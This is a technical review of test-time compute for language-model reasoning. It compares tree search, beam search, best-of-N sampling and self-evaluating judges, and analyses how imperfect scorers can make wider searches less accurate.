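| LiteSearch (batch version) | 23.6% | 27.1% | 28.1% | 71.1% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
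| Budget-Guided MCTS | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

Adding a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a second test of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 gives six comparisons at each budget. Standard tree search lost to repeated sampling in four of the six at 10,000 tokens and tied in the other two. It won three at 20,000 and two at 30,000. These results are a little better than those in Wu and colleagues' tests, where tree search lost to sampling at every budget, but they don't amount to a reliable gain.

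AB-MCTS-M lost most of the lead it had shown on programming problems. With Llama it was more than ten points behind repeated sampling at 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, and with Qwen3-32B the two were about level. Miyamoto and colleagues point to the smaller budgets and to the feedback, which was only a score. The second explanation fits another of their results. When Llama repeatedly revised its own solution, accuracy was 24.9% after 10,000 tokens and 24.1% after 30,000, only slightly above the 22.4% of a single chain. A model can learn something about what to fix from failed tests but not from a low score, so a method that uses part of its budget on revisions will waste many of them when the only feedback is a score.

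Budget-Guided MCTS makes the search wide at first and narrower as the tokens run out. If ρ is the share of the budget still unspent, the method multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ. Applied to the earlier example at *c* = 1.4, with the visit counts held fixed and no prior, this would make the search switch from B to A once it had spent about 56% of its budget. Two other rules push in the same direction. A bonus for deeper nodes grows as ρ falls, which encourages the search to finish what it has started. The option of adding a new child to a node gets the score

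$$\mu + \lambda\rho\sigma^2,$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the existing children's scores and λ is a constant, set to 1. For two children scored 0.9 and 0.1 this is 0.66 at the start and falls towards 0.50, so disagreement among the children justifies another attempt early in the search but not at the end.

This method beat repeated sampling in four of the six comparisons at 10,000 tokens and tied the other two. It won all six at 20,000, and at 30,000 it won four, tied one and lost one. The margins are mostly small. MATH-500 has 134 problems at its hardest level, so the four-point lead with Qwen3-32B at 20,000 tokens is five or six problems. It's also unclear how much each rule contributes. In tests with Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 56.4% accuracy without the bonus for deeper nodes and 56.2% with it.

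The repeated-sampling baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. Miyamoto and colleagues found that their scorer rated nearly all solutions close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to choose among several plausible ones. With Qwen3-32B, repeated sampling stayed at 76.6% when the tokens were tripled, as one would expect if poor answer selection were limiting it. A majority vote might have made better use of the extra samples, but the mathematics tests didn't include one.

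Their physics results seem to favour search much more. On 120 undergraduate problems, the accuracy of standard tree search with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21.1% at 10,000 tokens to 26.1% at 30,000, while that of repeated sampling rose from 14.2% to 15.0%. But no suitable scorer existed for partial physics solutions, so the program completed each one five times and scored it by how many completions matched the reference answer. This means the correct answers guided the tree search, whereas repeated sampling chose its final answer by majority vote. The physics test therefore shows how much a very good scorer could add, not how much a user without the answers would gain.

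### Running out of tokens before the first answer

Standard tree search does worst at the smallest budget partly because it may not have finished a solution by then. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, measured how often this happens. They ran a form of Monte Carlo tree search called DPTS with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 output tokens, and counted the problems for which it produced at least one complete answer, right or wrong. For comparison they ran SSDP, the method from *Chopping Trees* that merges similar branches. These are the shares for Llama-3.1-8B:

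| Token limit | MATH-500, DPTS | MATH-500, SSDP | GSM8K, DPTS | GSM8K, SSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26.0% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 94.2% |
| 5,000 | 46.6% | 76.2% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| 8,000 | 62.2% | 81.8% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| 10,000 | 68.8% | 82.0% | 99.2% | 93.6% |

At 3,000 tokens, DPTS had not completed a solution for 74% of the MATH-500 problems. It had spread its tokens over the early steps of many branches while its value estimates were still too noisy to identify the better ones. GSM8K solutions are shorter, so the search completed one sooner.

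For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracy figures show how much of the error on MATH-500 came from unfinished problems and how much from wrong answers. At 3,000 tokens the error rate was 76.6%, with 70.6 points from problems without a finished answer and 6.0 from wrong answers. At 10,000 tokens it was 54.5%, with 28.8 points from unfinished problems and 25.7 from wrong answers. The whole improvement came from finishing more solutions. The search is mostly catching up with a single chain, which finishes an answer at once, though a curve like this can look like steady progress from better exploration.

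Mahila and colleagues didn't test independent sampling, but Miyamoto and colleagues' counts give an idea of how it would have done. In their runs, Llama-3.1-8B finished about eleven independent solutions to each of the hardest MATH-500 problems in 10,000 tokens, or one for every 900. At that rate, the model would finish three solutions in 3,000 tokens, a budget at which DPTS usually finished none.

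The same problem can persist at larger budgets if a search keeps widening. When Miyamoto and colleagues had AB-MCTS-M generate single steps instead of whole solutions, it kept opening new branches near the root. With Llama and 10,000 tokens per problem, it averaged fewer than one finished answer per run across all 60 AIME problems. At 30,000 tokens it averaged about nine, while repeated sampling produced over a thousand. Fixed-width beam search can also have this problem. With Qwen2.5-7B at 10,000 tokens, a beam of five with ten candidates per node solved 32.8% of the hardest MATH-500 problems, compared with 49.3% for a single chain.

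SSDP reaches an answer sooner because merging leaves fewer branches to extend, but it can't recover a branch it has merged away. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. It used roughly 2,000 tokens per problem whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000, so a larger budget helped very little.

### When accuracy falls as rollouts increase

More rollouts can make a search worse even when it has plenty of finished answers. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found this in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, using a search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. The search runs its rollouts from the current position, commits to one step, and repeats from there. It explores with PUCT, then favours the step with the most visits. They used Llama2-7B, fine-tuned for each task and paired with a trained value network.

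| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the small budget is 500 to 2,000 tokens and the large budget is 16,000 to 18,000. On the Game of 24, the large budget is 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in the trees that led to wrong answers, the AlphaZero-style search had concentrated its visits on a few steps. A step that looks good early collects visits, and the final choice depends on visits, so more rollouts can entrench an early mistake.

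Their replacement, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides its rollouts among the possible next steps. It first gives each candidate the score ln *p* + *g*, where *p* is the model's probability for the step and *g* is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, generated as −ln(−ln *u*) with *u* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then keeps the *M* highest-scoring candidates, which is equivalent to drawing *M* steps at random, without replacement, in proportion to their probabilities.

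Sequential Halving then compares these steps in rounds, dropping the worse half after each round. With 8 steps and 24 rollouts, there are three rounds of 8 rollouts. Each step gets one rollout in the first round, the remaining four get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third. Both finalists have had seven rollouts by the end, so a step can't win just because it attracted more visits.

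The ranking after each round adds to each step's score its estimated value multiplied by the sum of 50 and the highest visit count. When that count is seven, a lead of 0.1 in estimated value adds 5.7 to the score, enough to overtake a step to which the model assigned almost 300 times the probability. ReSCALE thus relies heavily on the value network, and its more even division of rollouts can't correct a network that consistently gives the wrong step a higher value.

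In a separate GSM8K test with 50 rollouts per step, the full method reached 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. The decline of the AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K is also fairly clear, since the drop of 3.1 points is several times the spread between settings. ReSCALE's continued rise is less clear, because going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the tokens but added only half a point, which is within that spread. The budget levels also changed the tree's width and depth along with the number of rollouts, so the curves don't show the effect of any one of these alone.

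Best-of-32 scored 53.4% on GSM8K with 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on the Game of 24 with 2,500. On average, both tree searches beat it even at their small budgets. At its large GSM8K budget, however, the AlphaZero-style search used about five times as many tokens as best-of-32 for practically the same accuracy. Ugadiarov and colleagues report no best-of-N results at larger budgets, so we can't tell whether ReSCALE keeps its lead over sampling at 16,000 tokens.

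Visit counts can also lead a search to explore the same idea repeatedly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, give an example from a real tree. One branch solves a problem by substitution and has eight visits. A second uses the same substitution in different words, a third takes a different approach, and each of these has one visit. UCT gives the second and third the same exploration bonus, although the first branch's eight visits already provide evidence about the second. In a simplified model with a single best option, they prove that if every inferior idea appears in *m* equivalent wordings, a search that counts each wording separately eventually loses *m* times as much reward as one that shares counts between them.

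Their remedy estimates how familiar an idea is from the model's internal representation of the text. Each time a representation comes up, the program pairs it with a new random list of +1s and −1s and trains a small predictor to reproduce the list. Because the values are random, the predictor's best guess is their average, and the average of *n* such values has an expected square of 1/*n*. A prediction close to zero therefore suggests that similar text has come up many times in the search. Using these shared counts instead of ordinary ones raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. But both models had been trained with the shared counts, which may have put the ordinary counts at a disadvantage.

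## Why can a wider search raise the error rate?

Snell and colleagues found that beam search got worse on easy problems as its budget grew. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that extra rollouts lowered the accuracy of an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K. The usual explanation is that more candidates give an imperfect scorer more chances to make a mistake that decides the outcome. Whether extra candidates do harm depends on the kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

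### The luckiest wrong candidate

Suppose each score is a candidate's true quality plus random noise that averages zero. A search keeps the highest score, which usually belongs to a candidate whose noise was positive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring of 3 equally bad candidates scores 0.85σ above its true quality on average. This excess rises to 1.74σ with 15 candidates and 2.83σ with 255.

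Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to estimate how wide a beam search should be. In their model, a pool of *n* candidates contains one right candidate and *n* − 1 wrong ones, and the right one's true quality is higher by a gap Δ. The luckiest wrong candidate gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(*n* − 1)), using the natural logarithm. The right candidate's noise averages zero because it is a single draw. They expect search to help as long as the gap exceeds the bonus:

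$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n < 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side is their maximum useful pool size. In their beam search, each of the *k* partial solutions gets *k* continuations, so the pool size is *n* = *k*² and the maximum useful beam width is the square root of the maximum useful pool size, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Maximum useful pool | Beam width | Largest pool with the exact average bonus below Δ |
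|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | about 440 |

The useful pool grows exponentially with the square of Δ/σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues conclude that money is better spent on improving the scorer than on widening the search. The last column differs because the square-root formula is accurate only for very large pools. With 15 wrong candidates, the formula gives a bonus of 2.33σ instead of 1.74σ, so its estimate of the useful pool is several times smaller than the model implies.

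### A test with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They ran beam search at widths of 1 to 4 with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At width 1, the model writes only one sample for each step, so there is nothing to select.

One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model that wrote it. The search preferred low perplexity, which amounts to trusting the model's own confidence. The other scorer was the Math-Shepherd PRM. These are the error rates:

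| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 28.7% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 40.3% | 41.6% | 41.5% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 57.6% | 58.0% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 28.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 40.8% | 36.6% | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 57.7% | 49.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% |

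With perplexity as the scorer, widening the beam from 1 to 4 made no difference for Qwen, but Llama dropped 5.4 points and Mistral 3.9. With the PRM, the same change improved Qwen by 3.4 points, Llama by 6.2 and Mistral by 8.9.

This is good evidence that the value of width depends on the scorer, but it hardly tests the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ. They inferred a maximum useful width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM from the same accuracies the formula was supposed to predict. They didn't find a width at which the PRM search began to get worse. Testing larger widths would have taken a lot of compute, since a width of 4 already took about a week on one A100 GPU for each subject and random seed.

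The declines under perplexity are also uncertain. Going by the reported standard errors, Llama's drop of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 3.6, and Mistral's drop of 3.9 points has a standard error of about 3.1. Those figures include differences between subjects, so comparing the results subject by subject might give a clearer answer.

To see how the failures happen, Dalal and colleagues looked at Mistral's high-school biology runs, where accuracy fell from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4 with perplexity scoring. They examined 25 questions that the model got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4. The wrong solution consistently had the better score, a pattern they call reward inversion. But a search that picks the best-scoring of many candidates will usually end with a better score than a single sample, whether its answer is right or wrong. The comparison would be more informative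 if it included questions that only the wider search got right.

They also propose treating a small gap between the top two candidates as a warning sign, which can be checked without an answer key. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections in these runs, the gap was less than 0.1, so a small amount of noise could change which one was selected. A small gap is a useful hint, but it does no harm when both candidates are right.

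### What if right candidates multiply too?

The model behind the formula has exactly one right candidate, however large the pool. A random pick is then right 25% of the time from a pool of four and 6% of the time from a pool of sixteen, so in this model the generator gets worse as the search widens. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that several right candidates would make selection easier, and they describe their useful width as a lower bound on the safe width. They also write that going beyond it "actively degrades performance", which a lower bound can't show.

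In these experiments, the candidates for a step are independent samples from the model, so doubling the samples should double the expected number of both right and wrong candidates. Chance can raise the scores of right candidates too, and their average score is already higher than that of wrong ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. If each of *N* candidates is right with probability *p*, the top-scoring one is right with probability

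$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y)^{N-1}\big],$$

where *Y* is the score of a right candidate and *H*(*y*) is the chance that a randomly chosen candidate scores below *y*. Each candidate has a chance *p* of being right, and it wins if the other *N* − 1 all score lower.

The table below shows a new calculation with invented inputs, not a result from any cited paper. It gives the error rate of the top-scoring pick under four sets of assumptions. In the first two, the noise is Gaussian and Δ = σ, for which the useful-pool formula gives a limit of two candidates. In the last three, each candidate is right with probability 0.25.

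| Pool size | One right candidate, Gaussian noise | A quarter right, Gaussian noise | A quarter right, 2% wrong and overrated | A quarter right, 2% wild scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% | 36% | 35% |
| 16 | 74% | 36% | 28% | 21% |
| 64 | 89% | 23% | 73% | 54% |
| 256 | 96% | 15% | 99% | 75% |

If only one candidate is right, the error rate rises quickly as the pool grows, as Dalal and colleagues' analysis suggests. Even so, in a pool of sixteen the scorer picks the right candidate 26% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. If the share of right candidates stays fixed, the error rate with the same noisy scorer keeps falling as the pool grows, far beyond the supposed limit of two candidates.

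It keeps falling because a very high score is stronger evidence than a moderately high one. If wrong candidates average zero, a candidate with score *y* is more likely to be right by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta y-\Delta^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows without limit as *y* rises. A larger pool has a higher winning score on average, and that winner is more likely to be right.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *ROC-n-reroll*. An ROC curve plots the share of right answers that a scorer accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, at every threshold. If the curve for a problem is concave, the accuracy of best-of-N never falls as *N* grows. Gaussian noise of equal variance always produces a concave curve. The limit that accuracy approaches as *N* grows depends on the curve's slope at the origin, where the threshold is so strict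 that the scorer accepts almost nothing. For equal-variance Gaussian noise, that slope is infinite, so the error rate tends to zero.

In this setting, even a useless scorer does no harm if Δ = 0 and the noise is independent of correctness, because its top pick is as likely to be correct as a random one. Pure noise could therefore explain Qwen's flat results with perplexity, but not the declines for Llama and Mistral. If those declines are real, perplexity must have systematically favoured wrong steps.

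The fourth column of the table shows the effect of a systematic scoring error. The scorer rates 2% of all candidates above everything else even though they are wrong, and it ranks the rest perfectly. The top pick is right if the pool contains a right candidate and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.98^*N* − 0.73^*N*. The error rate falls to about 23% at eight or nine candidates, then rises towards 100%. Given one right and one wrong candidate, this scorer ranks the right one higher 97% of the time, but as in the ten-step tree, high accuracy on pairs doesn't keep the error rate low in a wide search.

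Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are rare but not negligible, has a milder effect. In the last column, 2% of scores are far too high, for right and wrong candidates alike. Once the pool is large enough to contain several such scores, the search selects a candidate with one of them, and that candidate is right only a quarter of the time. The error rate rises back to that of a single sample but not above it. It would exceed that rate only if the extreme scores went disproportionately to wrong candidates. This can happen even when no recognisable type of mistake is overrated. With Gaussian noise, it is enough for the scores of wrong candidates to vary more than those of right ones.

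The one-right-candidate model fits some searches. When a language model lists distinct options, as in the Game of 24, it may run out of useful first moves early, and a longer list then adds only wrong ones. The assumption that noise is independent is also questionable in a tree. The perplexity scores in Dalal and colleagues' test covered the entire text up to the current step, so candidates with the same parent shared most of their text and probably much of their scoring error.

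Dalal and colleagues also suggest subtracting the estimated bonus from the winning score, though they haven't tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score in a pool wouldn't change their order, so the correction could help only when comparing winning scores from pools of different sizes or comparing a winning score with that of an unselected sample.

### Which mistakes do real scorers make?

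Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B had given to MATH-500 problems, along with the verdicts of eight language-model judges on each. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Because the judges did not err independently, asking more of them failed to expose most of these mistakes. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The accuracy of the selected answers barely changed, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the nine calls raised it by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

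These judges only accept or reject, which limits the damage. If a program picks at random among accepted answers, its accuracy on a problem with *N* samples is

$$\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big),$$

where *a* is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all. This never falls as *N* grows. With the MATH-500 acceptance rates for one judge and a quarter of samples right, the error rate is 77% for one sample, 63% for four and 62% in the limit. Most of the remaining error comes from accepted wrong answers, so more samples cannot remove it. To make the error rate rise on a single problem, a program has to do something more selective, such as always taking the highest score.

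*UniScale* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It analysed 105,840 scored samples and concluded that its scorer's ratings of wrong answers were spread out at random, not systematically high. Given one right and one wrong answer, the scorer rated the right one higher about 81% of the time. This is reassuring for small pools. In large pools, however, which answers get the very highest scores matters more than the overall figure, and wrong answers can fill the top places just because their scores vary widely.

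Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed this rise in errors on GSM8K with the OASST reward model. As they drew more samples, best-of-N's accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising. They attribute the fall to the reward model's errors on unusual answers, which a small pool seldom contains. Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the selected answers can drift from what the language model would ordinarily write. Its accuracy did not fall as they added samples.

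*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-N and uses a related remedy. Its method trains a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the predictor does badly on a new answer, that answer is probably unlike those the reward model handles well, so the method lowers the answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy kept improving as *N* grew.

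Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small validation set before widening a beam. This trial can reveal a scorer that is already doing harm, but it can't establish that width 16 is safe. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, best-of-*N* curves that are identical up to any chosen *N* can go on to reach either zero or perfect accuracy. On one GSM8K question, several scorers gave almost identical results up to three samples and then diverged.

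A wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer, for example when a faulty program gets into use. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled this with coding tests that sometimes pass faulty programs. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, because further attempts increasingly produced faulty programs that passed. More attempts stopped being worthwhile even though they still raised the chance of finding a correct program.

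### When the beam drops every right path

Beam search can't return to a step it has dropped, so a scoring mistake can discard a partial solution that would have led to the right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured the effect on GSM8K. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write solutions and trained a scorer to predict whether a partial solution would reach the right answer. Their beam search generated eight continuations for every place in the beam, and its width equalled the number of finished solutions. The failure rates below are 1 − pass@N, so they don't depend on how a final answer is chosen.

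| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary beam search | Uncertainty-aware beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 24.6% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 15.3% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 9.2% | 14.2% | 9.5% |

Ordinary beam search was far ahead of sampling with one solution, about level at eight, and five points behind at sixteen. Its failures were still falling, but so slowly that sampling overtook it. Yu, Li and Wang call this a scaling flaw. Their earlier study traced it to scorers that rank candidates wrongly and so discard every path that could still succeed. The problem was worse on harder questions and on questions unlike the scorer's training data.

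Search's early lead also comes from comparing methods by the number of finished solutions instead of by compute. A beam of width 1 generates eight candidates for each step, so it produces about as much text as eight independent samples. It failed on 24.6% of problems, while all eight samples failed on only 15.3%. This comparison somewhat favors sampling, because the beam returns a single answer, whereas the eight samples still require a way to choose among them.

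Ordinary search got worse when the beam stayed at sixteen places and the number of candidates per round rose from 32 to 256. This may be because overrated wrong candidates can fill the beam more easily when the pool is larger. To take all sixteen places, they must make up half of a pool of 32 but only a sixteenth of a pool of 256. If 10% of candidates are overrated, they fill about three places when there are 32 candidates and all sixteen when there are 256.

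The same arithmetic explains why a wider beam may not help. If the search generates eight candidates for each place in the beam, overrated candidates can fill the beam when they make up an eighth of the pool, however wide the beam is. Independent sampling has no such threshold, because a correct solution doesn't have to outscore other candidates to be completed.

A scorer's small preferences also build up over a long solution. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which each step can be *a*, *b* or *c*, and any solution without a *c* is acceptable. The scorer detects *c* perfectly but slightly overrates solutions whose latest step is *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, a solution of 100 steps contains about 52 *a*'s on average instead of 50, which is hard to notice. At 10,000 steps the average is about 5,240 instead of 5,000, a difference of almost five standard deviations. All these solutions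 are still acceptable, but in a real problem a slight preference for a certain kind of step could steer the search away from the right answers.

Yu, Li and Wang address this by treating ratings of unfamiliar steps as less certain. Their scorer has ten components, trained so that their ratings agree on familiar kinds of solution and differ on unfamiliar ones. For each place in the beam, the program combines the components with new random weights, rates all the candidates, and keeps the top one. A candidate with a mediocre average rating can therefore be kept if the components' ratings of it differ. This is a form of Thompson sampling, the method AB-MCTS uses to choose between new and revised solutions.

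At sixteen solutions, the randomness recovered 4.7 of the 5 points that ordinary search had lost to sampling. It also reduced the number of rounds in which the search discarded every promising candidate, by 14% where such candidates were rare and by 6% elsewhere. With only one solution, however, it raised the failure rate from 24.6% to 32.2%. A simpler rule, which added a fixed bonus for uncertainty to each candidate's average rating, did worse than ordinary search.

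The recovery only made search as good as repeated sampling, which used no scorer and generated much less text. Yu, Li and Wang also found that the method helped little on the harder MATH problems, where the scorer was poor. The scorer's components can agree on a wrong rating, and then random weights won't stop the search from discarding the right path.

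## How well can a model judge its own branches?

In the original Tree of Thoughts, the model rates its own steps, so the method needs no training data for a new task. But the search then depends on how well the model can judge its own work.

### How accurate must the judge be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated judges of known accuracy in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*. CodeLlama-13B wrote SQL database queries and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. The simulated judge had access to the right result but inverted its score with a set probability. When that probability is 10%, a right program outscores a wrong one in 81% of pairs, ties in 18% and loses in 1%. Breaking ties at random gives a pairwise accuracy of 90%.

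They used these judges for best-of-5 and for a tree search that adds one line or clause at a time. Tree search did worse than best-of-5 when the judge's accuracy was 80% or less, but at 90% it improved sharply and did better. Part of the reason is probably that the search scores a step by completing it several times and taking the highest score. If a step that can't lead to a correct answer is completed five times, a judge with 90% accuracy overrates at least one completion 41% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy 67% of the time. The search runs this risk at every step, while best-of-5 runs it only once.

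Real judges did much worse than the simulated ones. These are the results on Spider, a set of questions to answer with SQL queries:

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-5 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, judging its own queries | 58.2% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| The same, shown the result of running each query | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the result of running each query | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
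| Simulated perfect judge | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

A single query generated by always taking the most probable token was right 62.3% of the time, so letting CodeLlama choose among its own queries was worse than having no judge. Running the queries helped a great deal, but tree search had no lead even with a judge that was 90% accurate. The simulated judge made its mistakes at random, whereas a real one may overrate the same kind of wrong query every time. Chen and colleagues also measured pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of programs, whereas a search keeps producing new ones. The 90% figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a guarantee, and it comes from one small generator. GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% on GSM8K, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the search experiments because of its cost.

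### Comparing answers and adding samples

A year later, *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) got much better results from self-evaluation by using far more compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and judged the promising ones 50 times each. Before each verdict, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. The method chose the solution with the best average verdict, unless the top three were within 5 points of each other and gave different answers. In that case, the model compared each pair 100 times, finding where the two solutions diverged and deciding which was right at that point.

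| Test (number of problems) | Majority vote | Self-evaluation without comparisons | With comparisons | At least one of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

On MATH, self-evaluation did slightly worse than a majority vote when the model judged solutions one at a time, but better when it also compared them in pairs. The individual judgments hardly separated the three leading solutions, which had an average score of nearly 90%. Zhao and colleagues note that models often overlook an error but can recognise it when told where to look. Comparing two solutions helps with this because the model can check the places where they disagree.

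Self-evaluation can also find right answers that voting would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. That solution had an average verdict of 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the majority answer and 0.76 for the best-rated wrong one. The full procedure uses far more compute than voting, about 130 million tokens per AIME question. But 1,000 votes did no better than 200 on AIME or MATH, so a larger vote would not have matched it on either benchmark.

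Adding solutions also made selection more accurate. Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions with at least one right solution in the pool, so that better coverage couldn't explain an improvement. Accuracy on these questions still rose as the pool grew, an effect they call implicit scaling. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution written clearly enough to pass every check. Accuracy may also rise simply because a larger pool contains more right solutions, each with a chance of getting the top score, as in the earlier calculation with a fixed share of right candidates.

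Repeating the same judgement helps less. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Asking 16 times instead of once raised pairwise accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria brought it to 78.3%.

### Splitting the ranking error

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, explain why repetition soon stops helping. They measure a judge by its pairwise ranking error. For a problem with a set $\mathcal{C}^+$ of right solutions and a set $\mathcal{C}^-$ of wrong ones, it is

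$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}^+|\,|\mathcal{C}^-|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}^-}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}^+}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{s}_i \ge \hat{s}_j\big],$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the final score of solution *i*. This is the share of mixed pairs in which the wrong solution scores at least as high as the right one, so ties count as errors.

A language model's verdicts vary from run to run. For one pair, let *Z* be 1 if a run misranks it and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the probability that *Z* is 1. Because *Z* is always 0 or 1, *Z*² equals *Z*, and its variance is

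$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}[Z^2] - \mathbb{E}[Z]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Rearranging gives

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}},$$

and averaging over all mixed pairs splits the expected ranking error into the same two parts.

Suppose two judges both have a ranking error of 30%. An inconsistent judge misranks every pair 30% of the time, so its squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.21. A consistent judge misranks the same 30% of pairs every time, so its squared bias is 0.30 and its variance is zero. If each judge ranks every pair nine times and the majority decides, the inconsistent judge's error falls to about 10%, while the consistent judge's stays at 30%.

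The inconsistent judge's squared bias also falls, from 0.09 to 0.01. In Buvanesh and colleagues' measurements, bias likewise declined at first and then levelled off. Averaging more scores corrects any pair in which the right solution has the higher average, but it makes the mistake more certain when the wrong solution does. In the useful-pool formula from the previous section, repetition reduces the noise σ but cannot make a negative quality gap Δ positive.

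### Scoring in random groups

Their own method, SCORPIO, reduces the variance at a lower cost. It works as follows:

1. The program shuffles the *N* candidates and divides them into groups of *K*, normally four.
2. For each group, one call to the model compares the candidates and gives each a score from 1 to 10.
3. The program repeats this for *M* rounds with new random groups.
4. It averages each candidate's *M* scores and returns the candidate with the highest average.

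Scoring 128 candidates in groups of four takes 32 calls per round, compared with 128 calls to score them one at a time. Grouping also lets the model compare candidates. In one problem from the HMMT high-school competition, the task was to find the smallest value of a product of three positive numbers. Of 128 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, 45 gave the right answer, 1/576, and 67 reached 576 by assuming without justification that each number was greater than 1. The model gave one of those wrong solutions a 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 attempts when scoring it in random groups of four.

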